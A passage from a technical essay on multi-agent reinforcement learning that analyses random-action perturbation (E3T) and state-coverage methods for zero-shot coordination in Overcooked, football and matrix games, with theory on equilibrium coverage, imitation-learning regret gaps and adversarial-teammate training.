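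$$V(\pi_e',\pi_e)\;\ge\;V(\pi_e,\pi_e)-\frac{4\alpha\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In words, a learner that has adapted perfectly to the half-random partner loses at most the last term when it meets the unperturbed one.

The proof has three short steps. The mixture differs from $\pi_e$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in any state. A standard result then implies that swapping one for the other changes the value of any learner's policy by at most $\delta=2\alpha\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Applying this twice gives

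$$V(\pi_e',\pi_e)\ge V(\pi_e',\pi_p)-\delta\ge V(\pi_e,\pi_p)-\delta\ge V(\pi_e,\pi_e)-2\delta,$$

where the middle inequality holds because $\pi_e'$ is the best response to $\pi_p$.

The trouble is the size of the permitted loss. If rewards are never negative, the most that any team can earn is $\alpha+\gamma\alpha+\gamma^2\alpha+\dots=\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. The bound rules something out only if the permitted loss is smaller than this:

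$$\frac{4\alpha\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}<\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{4}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, the perturbation rate would have to be below 0.0025, or one random draw in 400 steps, for the bound on the loss to be less than the most the team can earn. Most of the Overcooked experiments use 0.3 or 0.5. At 0.5, the bound is $20{,}000\alpha$, which is 200 times the team's maximum of $100\alpha$.

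A cleverer proof wouldn't help much, because in some tasks a best response to a half-random partner can lose nearly all the available reward when paired with a normal one. Suppose the learner must commit to one of two strategies at the start. The tight strategy earns $\alpha$ per step until the partner first deviates and nothing after that. The loose strategy earns 1.5% of $\alpha$ per step, whatever the partner does. With six actions and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the first deviation comes after two or three steps on average, so the tight strategy is worth about $1.4\alpha$ and the loose one $1.5\alpha$. The learner therefore picks the loose strategy and, with a normal partner, gives up 98.5% of the available reward.

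I'd expect few real tasks to be this harsh, but whether a kitchen resembles one is a question for experiments.

 

The proposition also doesn't show how much reward agents lose by training with random replacements, because it doesn't include agents trained without them. It compares a new learner, $\pi_e'$, with the older policy $\pi_e$ from which the program built the partner. In E3T the partner is always a copy of the current learner, so once training settles, the two policies are the same and the inequality is trivially true. Any evidence that the loss is small has to come from measurement.

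A companion result gives a lower limit on the partner's entropy, which is higher the less predictable the partner is. With six actions, the paper's limit is negative for any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.74, which is uninformative because entropy can't be negative. This limit is easy to repair, because a mixture of two policies has at least the weighted average of their entropies. The partner therefore has at least $\varepsilon$ times the entropy of a uniformly random one.

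### Scores with imitation models and with people

Yan and colleagues tested their agents with imitation models, networks trained to copy recorded human play. The table gives the mean reward over the five layouts, with standard errors over five random seeds, and the hours needed to train one agent for Cramped Room.

| Training method | Mean reward | Training hours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 65.8 ± 5.5 | 0.5 |
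| PBT (evolving pool) | 66.8 ± 5.0 | 2.7 |
| FCP (pool of seeds and early versions) | 71.7 ± 3.7 | 7.6 |
| MEP (pool rewarded for variety) | 89.7 ± 7.1 | 17.9 |
| E3T | 114.1 ± 6.4 | 1.9 |

At 20 points per soup, self-play agents delivered about 3.3 soups per game, MEP agents 4.5 and E3T agents 5.7. E3T's lead over MEP is about 2.6 times its standard error, and E3T needed roughly a tenth of the training time. However, the average combines four layouts where E3T used $\varepsilon=0.5$ with one, Forced Coordination, where it used $\varepsilon=0$ and so replaced none of the partner's actions at random.

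Imitation models are also odd partners because they stand in one place most of the time, according to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024). A learner that can cook alone will do well with such a partner, and training with a half-random cook gives it plenty of practice at cooking alone. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checked whether testing with imitation models ranks training methods in the same order as testing with people. The rank correlation was 0.90 on Coordination Ring but only 0.60 on Counter Circuit.

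Yan and colleagues also recruited 20 people. Each played 30 one-minute rounds, three with E3T and three with MEP on every layout. E3T earned more on average, and participants rated it as more intelligent and more cooperative on all five layouts. The scores for the other methods came from earlier studies with different participants, so only E3T and MEP can be compared directly.

A larger independent trial supports the result on reward but raises doubts about E3T as a teammate. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) had 80 people play on Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. E3T earned the most reward with them, but they found it less adaptive than an agent trained by self-play on a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens, and it bumped into them more often. E3T had trained on both test layouts, while the other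 agent had trained on neither.

Training with half-random partners could plausibly cause collisions. A learner can't predict where such a partner will step next, so it gains little by giving way and may do better to carry on with its own work. The same habit would get in the way of a person who is walking somewhere on purpose. Jha and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and E3T's greater focus on score in a familiar kitchen could also account for the collisions.

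### Random actions or better predictions?

E3T adds random action replacements and a prediction module to self-play, so its lead doesn't by itself show that random actions help. Yan and colleagues trained versions with each addition alone and tested them with AI partners and with imitation models.

Random replacements alone beat self-play on four layouts but did worse on the fifth, Forced Coordination. The prediction module alone beat self-play on all five, and the combination had the highest average. The pattern was the same with both kinds of partner, which is fairly good evidence that each part contributes. But the paper shows these results only as bar charts, so readers can't tell exactly how much each part adds to the 48-point lead over self-play.

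Adding the prediction module to self-play and to MEP also raised both methods' scores with AI partners. E3T gives the partner random predictions, and replacing these with real ones lowered scores slightly on most layouts. Some of the benefit that seems to come from predicting the partner may therefore come from the variety that the random predictions add.

The random replacements also affect how well the module predicts. On Coordination Ring, a module trained at $\varepsilon=0.5$ predicted the imitation model's next action about 55% of the time, against about 40% for one trained at $\varepsilon=0$ and 17% for guessing. The replacements put the partner in more varied situations, which probably gives the module better training data. The 55% is hard to interpret, though, because a module that always predicted "stay still" would also score well with a partner that rarely moves.

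### How random should the partner be?

Yan and colleagues varied the perturbation rate on Coordination Ring from 0.1 to 0.9. Reward rose to a peak at 0.3 with AI partners and at 0.5 with the imitation model, then fell. They suggest that the imitation model's idleness explains the difference, since a partner that does little requires less coordination. The fall at high rates is consistent with a learner that has stopped relying on its partner, because at $\varepsilon=0.9$ three quarters of the partner's actions change and waiting for its help is rarely worthwhile.

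The right rate thus depends on the partner the learner will meet. For their tests with AI partners, Yan and colleagues used a rate of 0.5 on Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, 0.3 on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and 0 on Forced Coordination. They tuned the rate with the same kinds of partner they later used for scoring, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. A designer who doesn't know the future partners would have to guess the rate.

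Forced Coordination is the clearest failure. Yan and colleagues attribute it to the narrow space and to the lack of reward when the partner is too random. The tight and loose example suggests another reason. On the other layouts, the learner can fetch the missing onion itself or walk around the partner. In Forced Coordination, a cook on the pot side has no onions unless the partner passes them, so there is hardly any loose response to learn, and random replacements only make soups rarer.

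There may also have been little room for improvement on Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. Wang and colleagues found that self-play agents already did well with new partners on these two layouts, and that results there differed little between training methods.

At the other extreme, training in a one-move game works even when the partner's actions are almost entirely random. One player picks a row and the other a column of a 100 × 100 table. Nearly every square on the diagonal gives the maximum reward of 1, so agents from different runs can easily settle on different squares. The first column gives 1 in two rows, which makes it the best choice against a partner that picks rows at random. With $\varepsilon=0.99$, ten independently trained agents reached the maximum in cross-play, and only $\varepsilon=1$ failed. The random actions work like trembles, selecting one convention from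 many equally good ones. In Overcooked, the learner also needs a partner competent enough to produce some soup.

### Football: cost against gain

These Overcooked results don't measure how much reward agents lose by training this way, because Yan and colleagues don't report how E3T agents score with their own training partners there. They report those scores for a football task, which is also simpler to interpret because they left out the prediction module. Three agents try to score a goal against one defender and a goalkeeper, choosing among 19 actions. During training, the program replaced each agent's action with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$, but the paper doesn't state the value of $\varepsilon$.

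They trained three teams with each method. To test the agents with unfamiliar teammates, they filled the three positions with one agent from each team, which gives six possible line-ups. The numbers are win rates (how often the team scored a goal) with standard errors.

| Training method | Own team | Mixed teams, mean | Best mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.79 ± 0.08 | 0.07 ± 0.08 | 0.24 |
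| Random replacement | 0.76 ± 0.09 | 0.49 ± 0.21 | 0.78 |

In the paper's clearest measurement of the tradeoff, random replacement lowered performance by 0.03 with familiar teammates and raised it by 0.42 with unfamiliar ones. By the threshold formula from the first section, it improves average performance once more than $0.03/(0.03+0.42)$, or about 7%, of an agent's teams are unfamiliar.

The drop in performance and the gain are both uncertain. The standard error of the drop is about 0.12, four times the drop, so the data fit a true drop of zero or 0.15. At 0.15, the threshold would rise to 26%. The gain is 1.9 times its standard error, and the six line-ups aren't independent because they reuse the same three training runs. It's also unclear whether random replacements were still switched on when Yan and colleagues measured the 0.76. If they were, the true drop would probably be smaller.

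Wang and colleagues provide a better test of the gain. They used the same football scenario but built the test partners by rewarding them for particular habits of play. With each test partner, they scored an agent relative to one trained specially for that partner, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well. Self-play scored 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.24) and E3T scored 0.66 (0.59 to 0.74). The five population-based methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81, so E3T did worse than them in football, although it had beaten such methods in Overcooked.

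### When random partners add little

E3T training can leave agents' scores with their own training partners unchanged and still improve their cross-play scores very little. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, placed four agents in the middle of a 5 × 5 grid and rewarded them for reaching four different goals. Plain self-play agents and E3T agents both scored 990.0 with their own training partners. In cross-play, self-play agents scored 77.4 and E3T agents 130.8.

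Four agents can be assigned to four goals in 24 ways, and each training run settles on one. As in Hanabi, training with random slips prepares agents poorly for an unfamiliar partner that consistently follows a different convention. Kang and colleagues instead penalised each training partner for entering certain states, which pushed the partners into different but consistent strategies. Their agents scored 957.2 in cross-play. Their method also includes E3T's random actions and prediction module, so the improvement over E3T most likely comes from the consistent partners.

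Random partners can also slow learning when the task varies. Jha and colleagues found that E3T agents earned nothing in any of 100 unfamiliar kitchens, so the researchers tried combining E3T, at $\varepsilon=0.5$, with training on randomly generated kitchens. Adding E3T lowered the cross-play score on the five standard layouts from 130.51 to 28.21. It also cut the reward earned during training by about half. A half-random partner would lower training reward even for a perfect learner, but that effect can't explain the drop in cross-play, where partners no longer act at random. Jha and colleagues think the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

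More recent work suggests that the problem comes more from the added noise than from varying both partners and kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a pool of partners on varied kitchens and then trained a learner with that pool. The learner also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. With 73 human participants, it scored higher than agents trained on varied kitchens alone. The comparison didn't include E3T, so it isn't known which of the two methods would do better with people on a familiar layout.

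### Random actions as a routine ingredient

By 2025, some researchers were using random partner actions as a routine precaution. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents with memory learn to recognise how capable their partners are. To create reliable partners for these agents, they first trained one network to put ingredients in the pot and another to serve the soup. While each network trained, the cook beside it took a random action 30% of the time, and the network itself had a 30% chance of having to wait at any step. This was meant to stop the networks from depending on one partner's exact timing. The researchers didn't train a version without these disturbances, so their study doesn't show how much the disturbances helped.

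In another of their experiments, the learner itself trained with partners that ranged from almost always competent to almost always random. It could see only its own square and what it was holding. Each partner kept the same level of randomness for a whole game, so the learner could work out from the results how far to rely on it. With new partners across five layouts, these agents averaged 9.43 soups per game. Agents with the same kind of memory that had trained with a single partner averaged 5.8, and agents without memory averaged 1.08. E3T's partner, by contrast, is equally random in every game, so its learner gets no practice at telling a reliable partner from an unreliable one.

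## Which unfamiliar states random deviations reach

A learner can practise recovering only from situations that come up in training, so the value of random replacement depends on which situations it creates. Suppose the partner has six actions and the program draws replacements uniformly from all six at $\varepsilon=0.3$. Each particular wrong action then has a 5% chance at every step, and a particular sequence of $k$ wrong actions has a probability of $0.05^k$. The sequence can begin at roughly 400 points in a 400-step episode.

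| Length of the run | Chance from a given step | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 20 times per episode |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | Once per episode |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | Once in 20 episodes |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | Once in 8,000 episodes |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | Once in 26 billion episodes |

Independent noise therefore covers a wide range of brief deviations but almost no sustained ones. More training doesn't help much. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) trained Overcooked agents for 10 million steps, which at this rate would contain a given run of five about three times. Zhang and colleagues used 3 billion steps per agent, which would contain the same run about 940 times but would almost certainly not contain a given run of ten.

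The table's figures apply when the partner's own policy would never choose these actions. An action that the policy would choose anyway has a 75% chance of being taken, rather than 5%. If the policy would choose three of the five actions anyway, the run appears about once every two or three episodes. So noise produces detours that soon rejoin the partner's usual route far more often than it produces a different route.

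Five wrong actions in a row occur about once every three episodes. But 3,125 different sequences of five wrong actions are possible, and presumably few of them resemble the behaviour of a partner with a different plan.

Deviations also differ in how long their effects last. A cook carrying an onion can turn to the wrong counter and put it down in two actions, and the onion stays there until somebody moves it. Standing still for five steps takes five replacements and leaves the kitchen unchanged. I therefore expect random replacement to prepare a learner better for misplaced objects than for a late partner.

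### The Button Game

A one-move guessing game from Gessler and colleagues is the simplest demonstration that coverage can matter on its own. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. Bob sees which of $2N$ bulbs lights up and names the animal. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Button $a$ lights bulb $2a$ for a cat and bulb $2a+1$ for a dog, so Bob can always answer correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is even or odd.

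Agents from ten pairs trained in self-play did well with their own partners but failed with members of other pairs. Each pair had settled on particular buttons, so its Bob had never learned to read the other bulbs. Gessler and colleagues also trained a Bob with an Alice that pressed buttons uniformly at random, and this Bob scored perfectly in every pairing.

A completely random partner does no harm here because Alice needs no skill and can reach any state in one move. Milder noise should have worked too, because with ten buttons and $\varepsilon=0.3$, Alice would press each unused button about 30 times in a thousand games.

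The game is also unusual because Bob has a rule that is best whatever Alice does. Many team tasks have no such rule, and in those a learner that has trained in every state may still be unable to predict what its partner will do next.

### Starting from other agents' kitchens

To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked comes from missing states, Gessler and colleagues changed only where each training episode began.

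1. Ten agents play with one another in every pairing.
2. The program stores every tenth state from these games in a buffer.
3. Each agent trains in ordinary self-play, but every episode starts from a state drawn at random from the buffer.
4. The program refills the buffer with new games and repeats the cycle, ten times in all.

Each agent trains only with a copy of itself, learning to continue from kitchens as other pairs left them. It never trains with an unfamiliar or erratic partner. The comparison agents trained in ordinary self-play for the same number of steps.

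| Layout | Self-play score, standard | Self-play score, varied starts | Cross-play score, standard | Cross-play score, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 277 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 269 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 200 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 184 | 59 | 140 |

Cross-play scores more than doubled on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit and rose by 55 points on Forced Coordination. The other two layouts had no gap between self-play and cross-play scores to begin with. Self-play scores stayed level or rose.

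In theory, training from new starting positions should reduce reward from the usual start little, if at all. This does not change the rules of the kitchen or the partner's behaviour, and a pair of policies that does as well as possible from every state also does as well as possible from the usual start. Learning such policies only takes more network capacity and training time. Random replacement, by contrast, also makes the partner unreliable in ordinary states. The loose response can then become the better one in those states, and a learner that adopts it loses reward with a normal partner.

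Yan and colleagues set the perturbation rate to zero on the Forced Coordination layout when they tested E3T. The gain from varied starts on that layout suggests that it has unfamiliar states worth practising in, and that a half-random partner is a poor way to reach them.

However, I'd treat the experiment more as a diagnosis than as a method for cooperating with strangers. The test partners were the same ten agents whose games had filled the buffer, so the agents had already practised in much the same states that came up in the test. A real stranger might leave the kitchen in a state they hadn't practised in. The shared buffer could also have nudged the agents towards similar habits. For instance, if agents moved clockwise around Coordination Ring in most of the stored games, every agent would get more practice from positions reached by moving clockwise.

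Gessler and colleagues' view that missing states cause most of the failures fits Forced Coordination better than Coordination Ring. Varied starts removed 87% of the gap between self-play and cross-play in Forced Coordination and 40% in Coordination Ring, where 71 points remained. Some of those 71 points probably come from differences in skill, since a few agents with varied starts found faster strategies worth around 300 points, and a slower partner may not be able to keep up.

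Some of the rest could be a real clash of conventions. When Zhang and colleagues placed their self-play agents in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion, some tended to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. These agents had trained on a huge variety of kitchens, so a lack of variety is unlikely to explain the difference. Even in a familiar kitchen, two agents walking towards each other around a loop one square wide have to settle which one gives way.

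### Three misplaced objects

Wang and Liu used a single policy to control both cooks, so there was no separate partner. Before the episode began, the program made up to three changes to the kitchen, each putting an onion or a plate on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. The cooks could still work as usual after these changes. The program either chose the changes at random or searched for those most likely to make the policy depart from its usual actions.

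These are average scores over six kitchens:

| Training | Usual start | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Ordinary self-play, then a supervised phase and varied starts | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Ordinary agents lost almost 90% of their reward to a few objects that they could have ignored. They did even worse when Wang and Liu left out the random changes that often occurred in the agents' own games. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity itself was the problem.

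Varied starts raised the average score under random changes fourfold, but lowered the average by about 5 points on the usual start. Scores there fell in four kitchens and rose in two, and no difference reached twice its standard error.

The last row of the table gives results for an extra training step, meant for agents that would otherwise earn no reward to learn from in an altered kitchen. Wang and Liu first used supervised learning to teach the trained policy to act in altered kitchens roughly as it would in the usual one, and then had it practise with varied starts. This gave higher scores in all three conditions, including the usual start. A learner may therefore need some competence in an unfamiliar state before it can benefit from being put there. Random replacement has the same difficulty if the partner's errors leave the team with no reward.

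Chosen changes still did more damage than random ones after every kind of training. With varied starts, the average fell from 193 to 129, even though half of the altered starting states in training were chosen ones.

### When the recipe is hidden

In the original kitchens, each cook sees the whole current state and can in principle work out what to do from it. Gessler and colleagues built a harder benchmark, OvercookedV2, in which the recipe varies, only one cook can see it, and each cook sees only nearby squares. In the experiments, a team loses 20 points for delivering the wrong dish, so cooks who misunderstand each other can finish with a negative score.

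The benchmark has three kinds of task, each in a small and a larger kitchen. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can accept a penalty to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can build a code from that feedback. Demo Cook has neither the button nor the feedback, so the uninformed cook has to work out the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot.

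Gessler and colleagues tried varied starts here too. The table's last column comes from Chirra and colleagues, who had language models write the agents' policies as program code. The column gives the range over four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Task | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, standard | Cross-play, varied starts | Cross-play, written policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, small | 156 | −55 | −17 | 129 to 137 |
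| Grounded Coordination, ring | 165 | −12 | −16 | 130 to 150 |
| Test-Time Protocol, small | 161 | −81 | −55 | 155 to 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 137 | −30 | −12 | 120 to 218 |
| Demo Cook, small | 170 | 36 | 112 | 174 to 197 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 192 | 40 | 60 | 162 to 211 |

Agents trained from varied starting states scored below zero with unfamiliar partners on four of the six tasks. Self-play agents had learned codes, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter to announce a recipe. Starting practice with that ingredient on the counter doesn't help, because the learner practises with a copy of itself, which uses the same code.

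The clear gain is in the small Demo Cook kitchen, where the score rose from 36 to 112. This makes sense because an ingredient in the pot is evidence of the recipe, whoever put it there. However, scores vary a lot between pairings. In the small Grounded Coordination kitchen, for example, the rise from −55 to −17 is hard to interpret because the standard deviation for agents with varied starts was 115 points.

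Neither study replaced actions at random on these tasks. Doing so might lead the informed cook's partner to rely on the button or the delivery feedback, because both remain reliable when the informed cook's signals don't. But it would also make the useful signals less clear, as it does in Hanabi, and it wouldn't teach an agent to agree on a code with a stranger who uses a different one.

### What the November 2026 results change

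The written policies show that these tasks can be solved without practice with unfamiliar partners. Chirra and colleagues gave each model two hours to write and revise a policy using only self-play games, and told it that the policy would have to work with independently written partners. The resulting programs could detect when a partner wasn't following an established convention and try another one.

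The instruction mattered as well as the model's ability. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models produced policies with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Capable language models can therefore also write policies that rely on private conventions when they are given the wrong goal.

One of the models, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote alternative partners to test a draft policy against. This resembles perturbed training, but the model deliberately chose complete strategies, whereas random replacement changes single actions. A partner written as a program can easily deviate consistently for a hundred steps, which independent noise almost never does (see the table at the start of this section).

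These policies may agree partly because models trained on similar text share assumptions about what a sensible cook would do. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, yet its policies still beat every earlier method in cross-play, so shared common sense seems a more likely source of compatibility than memorised solutions. Human partners would have some of that common sense too.

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents they had trained with a pool of partners on the five original kitchens and 100 others, none of which were used in training. On both sets, these agents had the best average cross-play score of the methods compared. The study didn't include Gessler and colleagues' varied starts, so it doesn't show which approach covers states better.

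It does show the limits of varying the environment alone. In a second task, two agents earned a reward only if both reached the same one of two goals and stayed there. Self-play agents that had trained with many goal positions coped with new positions but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with a pool of partners. However many positions the agents have seen, they still have to coordinate with their partner on which goal to choose.

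### What data must contain to identify an equilibrium

In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) studied a related problem for which we know exactly how much coverage is enough. A learner has to find a Nash equilibrium of a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, using only a fixed set of recorded play.

The data must cover equilibrium play and every case in which only one player deviates from it, but need not cover cases in which both do. Cui and Du call this condition unilateral concentration and prove that no weaker condition is sufficient.

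Their proof uses a one-move game. The row player wants the number in the table to be high and the column player wants it to be low:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **A2** | unknown | 0.75 |

The data contain unlimited examples of three action pairs and none of the fourth, A2 with B1. If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is A1 with B1, because the row player would lose by switching to A2. If it is 1, the equilibrium is A2 with B2, because the column player would lose by switching to B1. The data fit both games equally well. Whatever strategies the learner chooses, the players' possible gains from switching total 0.25 or more in at least one of the two games.

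In either game, the missing pair is a deviation by one player. A learner can't tell whether a plan is stable without knowing what happens when a player deviates from it.

In a game with many steps, "anything at all" includes sustained deviations. Any perturbation rate above zero technically covers these, because every sequence of actions then has some chance of occurring. But the amount of data needed grows with a coefficient $C^*$, which compares how often a state arises under a deviation with how often it arises in the data:

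$$C^*=\max\frac{\text{frequency under a one-player deviation}}{\text{frequency in the data}}.$$

The maximum runs over all states, actions and one-player deviations. With $n$ recorded games, Cui and Du's error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{C^*/n}$. Suppose a state can be reached only by one particular sequence of five wrong actions. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, a partner that always plays this sequence reaches the state 3.2 million times as often as the noisy partner does, so $C^*$ is at least 3.2 million. Each further step in the sequence multiplies this lower bound by 20. The calculation at the start of this section therefore also shows how weak the guarantee becomes.

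These are contests, whereas the tasks in earlier sections mostly give all agents the same reward. If every member of a team follows the plan, the team is equivalent to a single agent choosing joint actions, and a single agent can learn the best policy from data covering only that policy. The team can therefore learn a good plan without learning what happens when a member departs from it, which may explain why self-play can produce excellent nominal reward but no tolerance of such departures.

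### Copying an expert perfectly and still failing

The same problem arises when agents learn from demonstrations. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) imagine a navigation app that learns to recommend routes to many drivers from an expert's recommendations. The obvious test is the *value gap*, the difference between how well drivers do when they all follow the expert and when they all follow the app. But drivers can also ignore recommendations. *Regret* is the most that any one driver could gain by ignoring them while the others still follow them, and the *regret gap* is the difference between the app's regret and the expert's.

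Tang and colleagues prove that a learner that perfectly copies the expert's demonstrated recommendations can have no value gap but a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game. In their example, following the expert's recommendations always leads along one path. If one agent disobeys at the first step, the group ends up on a path that never appears in the demonstrations. The learner has copied every recommendation it has seen, but nothing constrains what it recommends there.

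Suppose an obedient agent scores 0, and a deviating agent would also score 0 if the expert made the recommendations after the deviation. If the learner's arbitrary recommendations after a deviation instead give the deviator 1 point a step, disobeying gains it nearly 100 points in a 100-step game. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't change this gain.

The measure needs some care in a team with a shared reward. Regret counts what the deviator gains, and if everyone gets the same reward, a profitable deviation is good for the whole team. Tolerance concerns the opposite case, in which the deviation does harm and the others have to limit it. One part of Tang and colleagues' analysis applies directly, though. They split the gain from deviating into three terms:

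$$\begin{aligned}
J(\sigma,\phi)-J(\sigma)={}&\big[J(\sigma,\phi)-J(\sigma_E,\phi)\big]\\
&+\big[J(\sigma_E,\phi)-J(\sigma_E)\big]\\
&+\big[J(\sigma_E)-J(\sigma)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $J$ is the deviating agent's expected reward, $\sigma$ is the learner's policy, $\sigma_E$ is the expert's policy and $\phi$ is the deviation. The last term is the ordinary value gap, and the middle term is how much the deviation changes $J$ under the expert's policy. The first term compares the learner's and the expert's results after an agent has deviated. In a team, this term measures tolerance, and copying undisturbed play perfectly does not bound it.

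If the expert visits every state with probability at least $\beta$, ordinary copying does have a guarantee. The regret gap is then at most proportional to

$$\frac{e\,u\,H}{\beta},$$

where $e$ is the average copying error, $u$ limits how much one deviation can cost the expert, and $H$ is the length of the game. Adding random deviations to the demonstrations makes $\beta$ positive, but for a state that only one run of five wrong actions can reach, $1/\beta$ is again at least 3.2 million. The copying error would have to be minute for the bound to mean anything.

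Tang and colleagues avoid this factor with an algorithm called BLADES, which lets one agent at a time deviate from the learner's current policy, then asks the expert what to recommend in the resulting states. This is much like perturbed training, except that in reinforcement learning there is no expert to ask, and the learner has to find the right response from reward. In both cases, training has to include a good response to the deviation as well as the deviation.

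In its stated form, BLADES tries every possible deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for two-player contests that avoids this search, but the number of questions to the expert grows as the eighth power of the accuracy required. Halving the permitted error therefore takes 256 times as many questions. If the algorithm can use a routine that computes best responses, the number grows as the fourth power, so halving the error takes 16 times as many.

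### Which deviations are worth covering?

Freihaut and colleagues also find that, for copying to work in their setting, the demonstrations need to cover only the states that a player would reach by responding as well as possible to the learned policy. They can leave out states that only a pointless deviation would reach. But if the demonstrations miss states that matter, collecting more of them may not help. Freihaut and colleagues construct a game in which the gap to equilibrium stays the same size even with unlimited demonstrations and full knowledge of the rules.

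This suggests that perturbed training should replace an agent's actions with ones that partners are likely to take. Uniform noise mostly produces action sequences that no partner would. The best responses in Freihaut and colleagues' theory are suitable replacements for modelling an opponent that tries to win. To model a tired or confused teammate, a designer would instead use the teammate's typical mistakes, which would have to be learned from data or guessed.

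Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, identify a case where coverage hardly matters. If each expert's strategy is best whatever the others do, copying the experts with little error on ordinary demonstrations guarantees a result close to equilibrium. Bob's even-or-odd rule is such a strategy, but Bob has to learn it from reward and so still has to see all the bulbs. The paper also shows that without such strategies, even an exact copy can be badly exploitable if the experts never visit some states. It suggests adding to the data examples of weaker play and of one player deviating.

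They also show that coverage of states can't replace coverage of actions. In one three-state game, the experts play the same joint action in every state and earn two thirds of a point per step on average. Another pair of policies visits all three states exactly as often, so a learner judged only on which states it visits could not tell the two pairs apart. But the second pair loses a point per step because its members choose mismatched actions.

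### One agent or all of them?

An equilibrium depends on what one player can gain by deviating alone, so all these results require deviations by just one agent at a time. Five agents with six actions each have 7,776 possible joint actions in a single decision. Only 26 of these match the team's plan or differ from it in one agent's action.

Perturbing every agent at once rarely produces long stretches in which one agent deviates while the others behave normally. Suppose all five agents deviate independently on 25% of steps. The chance that a given four of them behave normally for ten steps is $0.75^{40}$, or about 1 in 100,000, so a learner would hardly ever see how one persistently odd teammate affects an otherwise reliable team. At a 5% deviation rate the chance is 13%, but then the fifth agent rarely deviates for even a few steps in a row. Perturbing only one agent avoids this conflict,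 because it can deviate often while the others stay reliable.

If any teammate might deviate, training should vary which agent it perturbs from game to game. Practice with a faulty passer may do little to prepare a team for a faulty goalkeeper. Cui and Du's condition covers deviations by either player. Ordinary exploration already supplies some of the cases that condition requires, those where the learner tries something new and its partner behaves normally.

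This doesn't show that perturbing one agent is better when several may fail together. The theory leaves out joint failures because they don't affect whether a plan is an equilibrium, but they matter a great deal to a team whose members all get the same bad sensor reading. A designer who expects shared faults would have to include them deliberately, since independent noise rarely produces the same fault in every agent.

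The coefficients above make coverage look harder than it often is, because they count every state separately. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) replaces the coefficient of Freihaut and colleagues with one based on features that states share. The new coefficient is never larger than the old one, since practice in one state can count towards similar states. Neural networks can also share experience between states, but without the guarantee. In Wang and Liu's experiment, practising from only ten altered kitchens raised scores fourfold under random changes.

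## Replacing a whole teammate for an episode

Random replacement at each step almost never produces a long deviation, so it gives a learner little practice with a teammate that keeps behaving wrongly. A direct way to provide that practice is to let an adversary, usually a learned one, control an agent for a whole episode. The designer must decide how many agents to replace this way, and how often.

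### Fixing the share of adversaries in advance

Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, tried this in a simulated factory. Four or eight agents move along conveyor belts between 25 machines, and each agent has four tasks to complete before it leaves. The team earns 1 point for each finished task and 1 for each agent that leaves with all its tasks done. It loses 0.1 points per time step for each agent still at work. Agents can share a square only at certain hubs, so an adversary can do a lot of harm by blocking the others.

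The Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS) keeps a normal policy and an adversarial policy for every agent. Before each episode, the program picks at random which agents will follow their adversarial policies. The antagonist ratio, meaning the adversaries' share of the team, stays at 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% throughout training. Both sides learn after every episode. Only the adversaries can tell which agents are on their side.

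Phan and colleagues then tested agents trained with one share of adversaries against adversaries trained at a different share. They measured the completion rate, the proportion of normal agents that finish their tasks and reach the exit. Agents trained without adversaries never got above 50% when adversaries made up at least three quarters of the team. Agents trained with 75% adversaries coped well with such teams, but in the eight-agent factory their completion rate was lower when their partners had trained only to cooperate.

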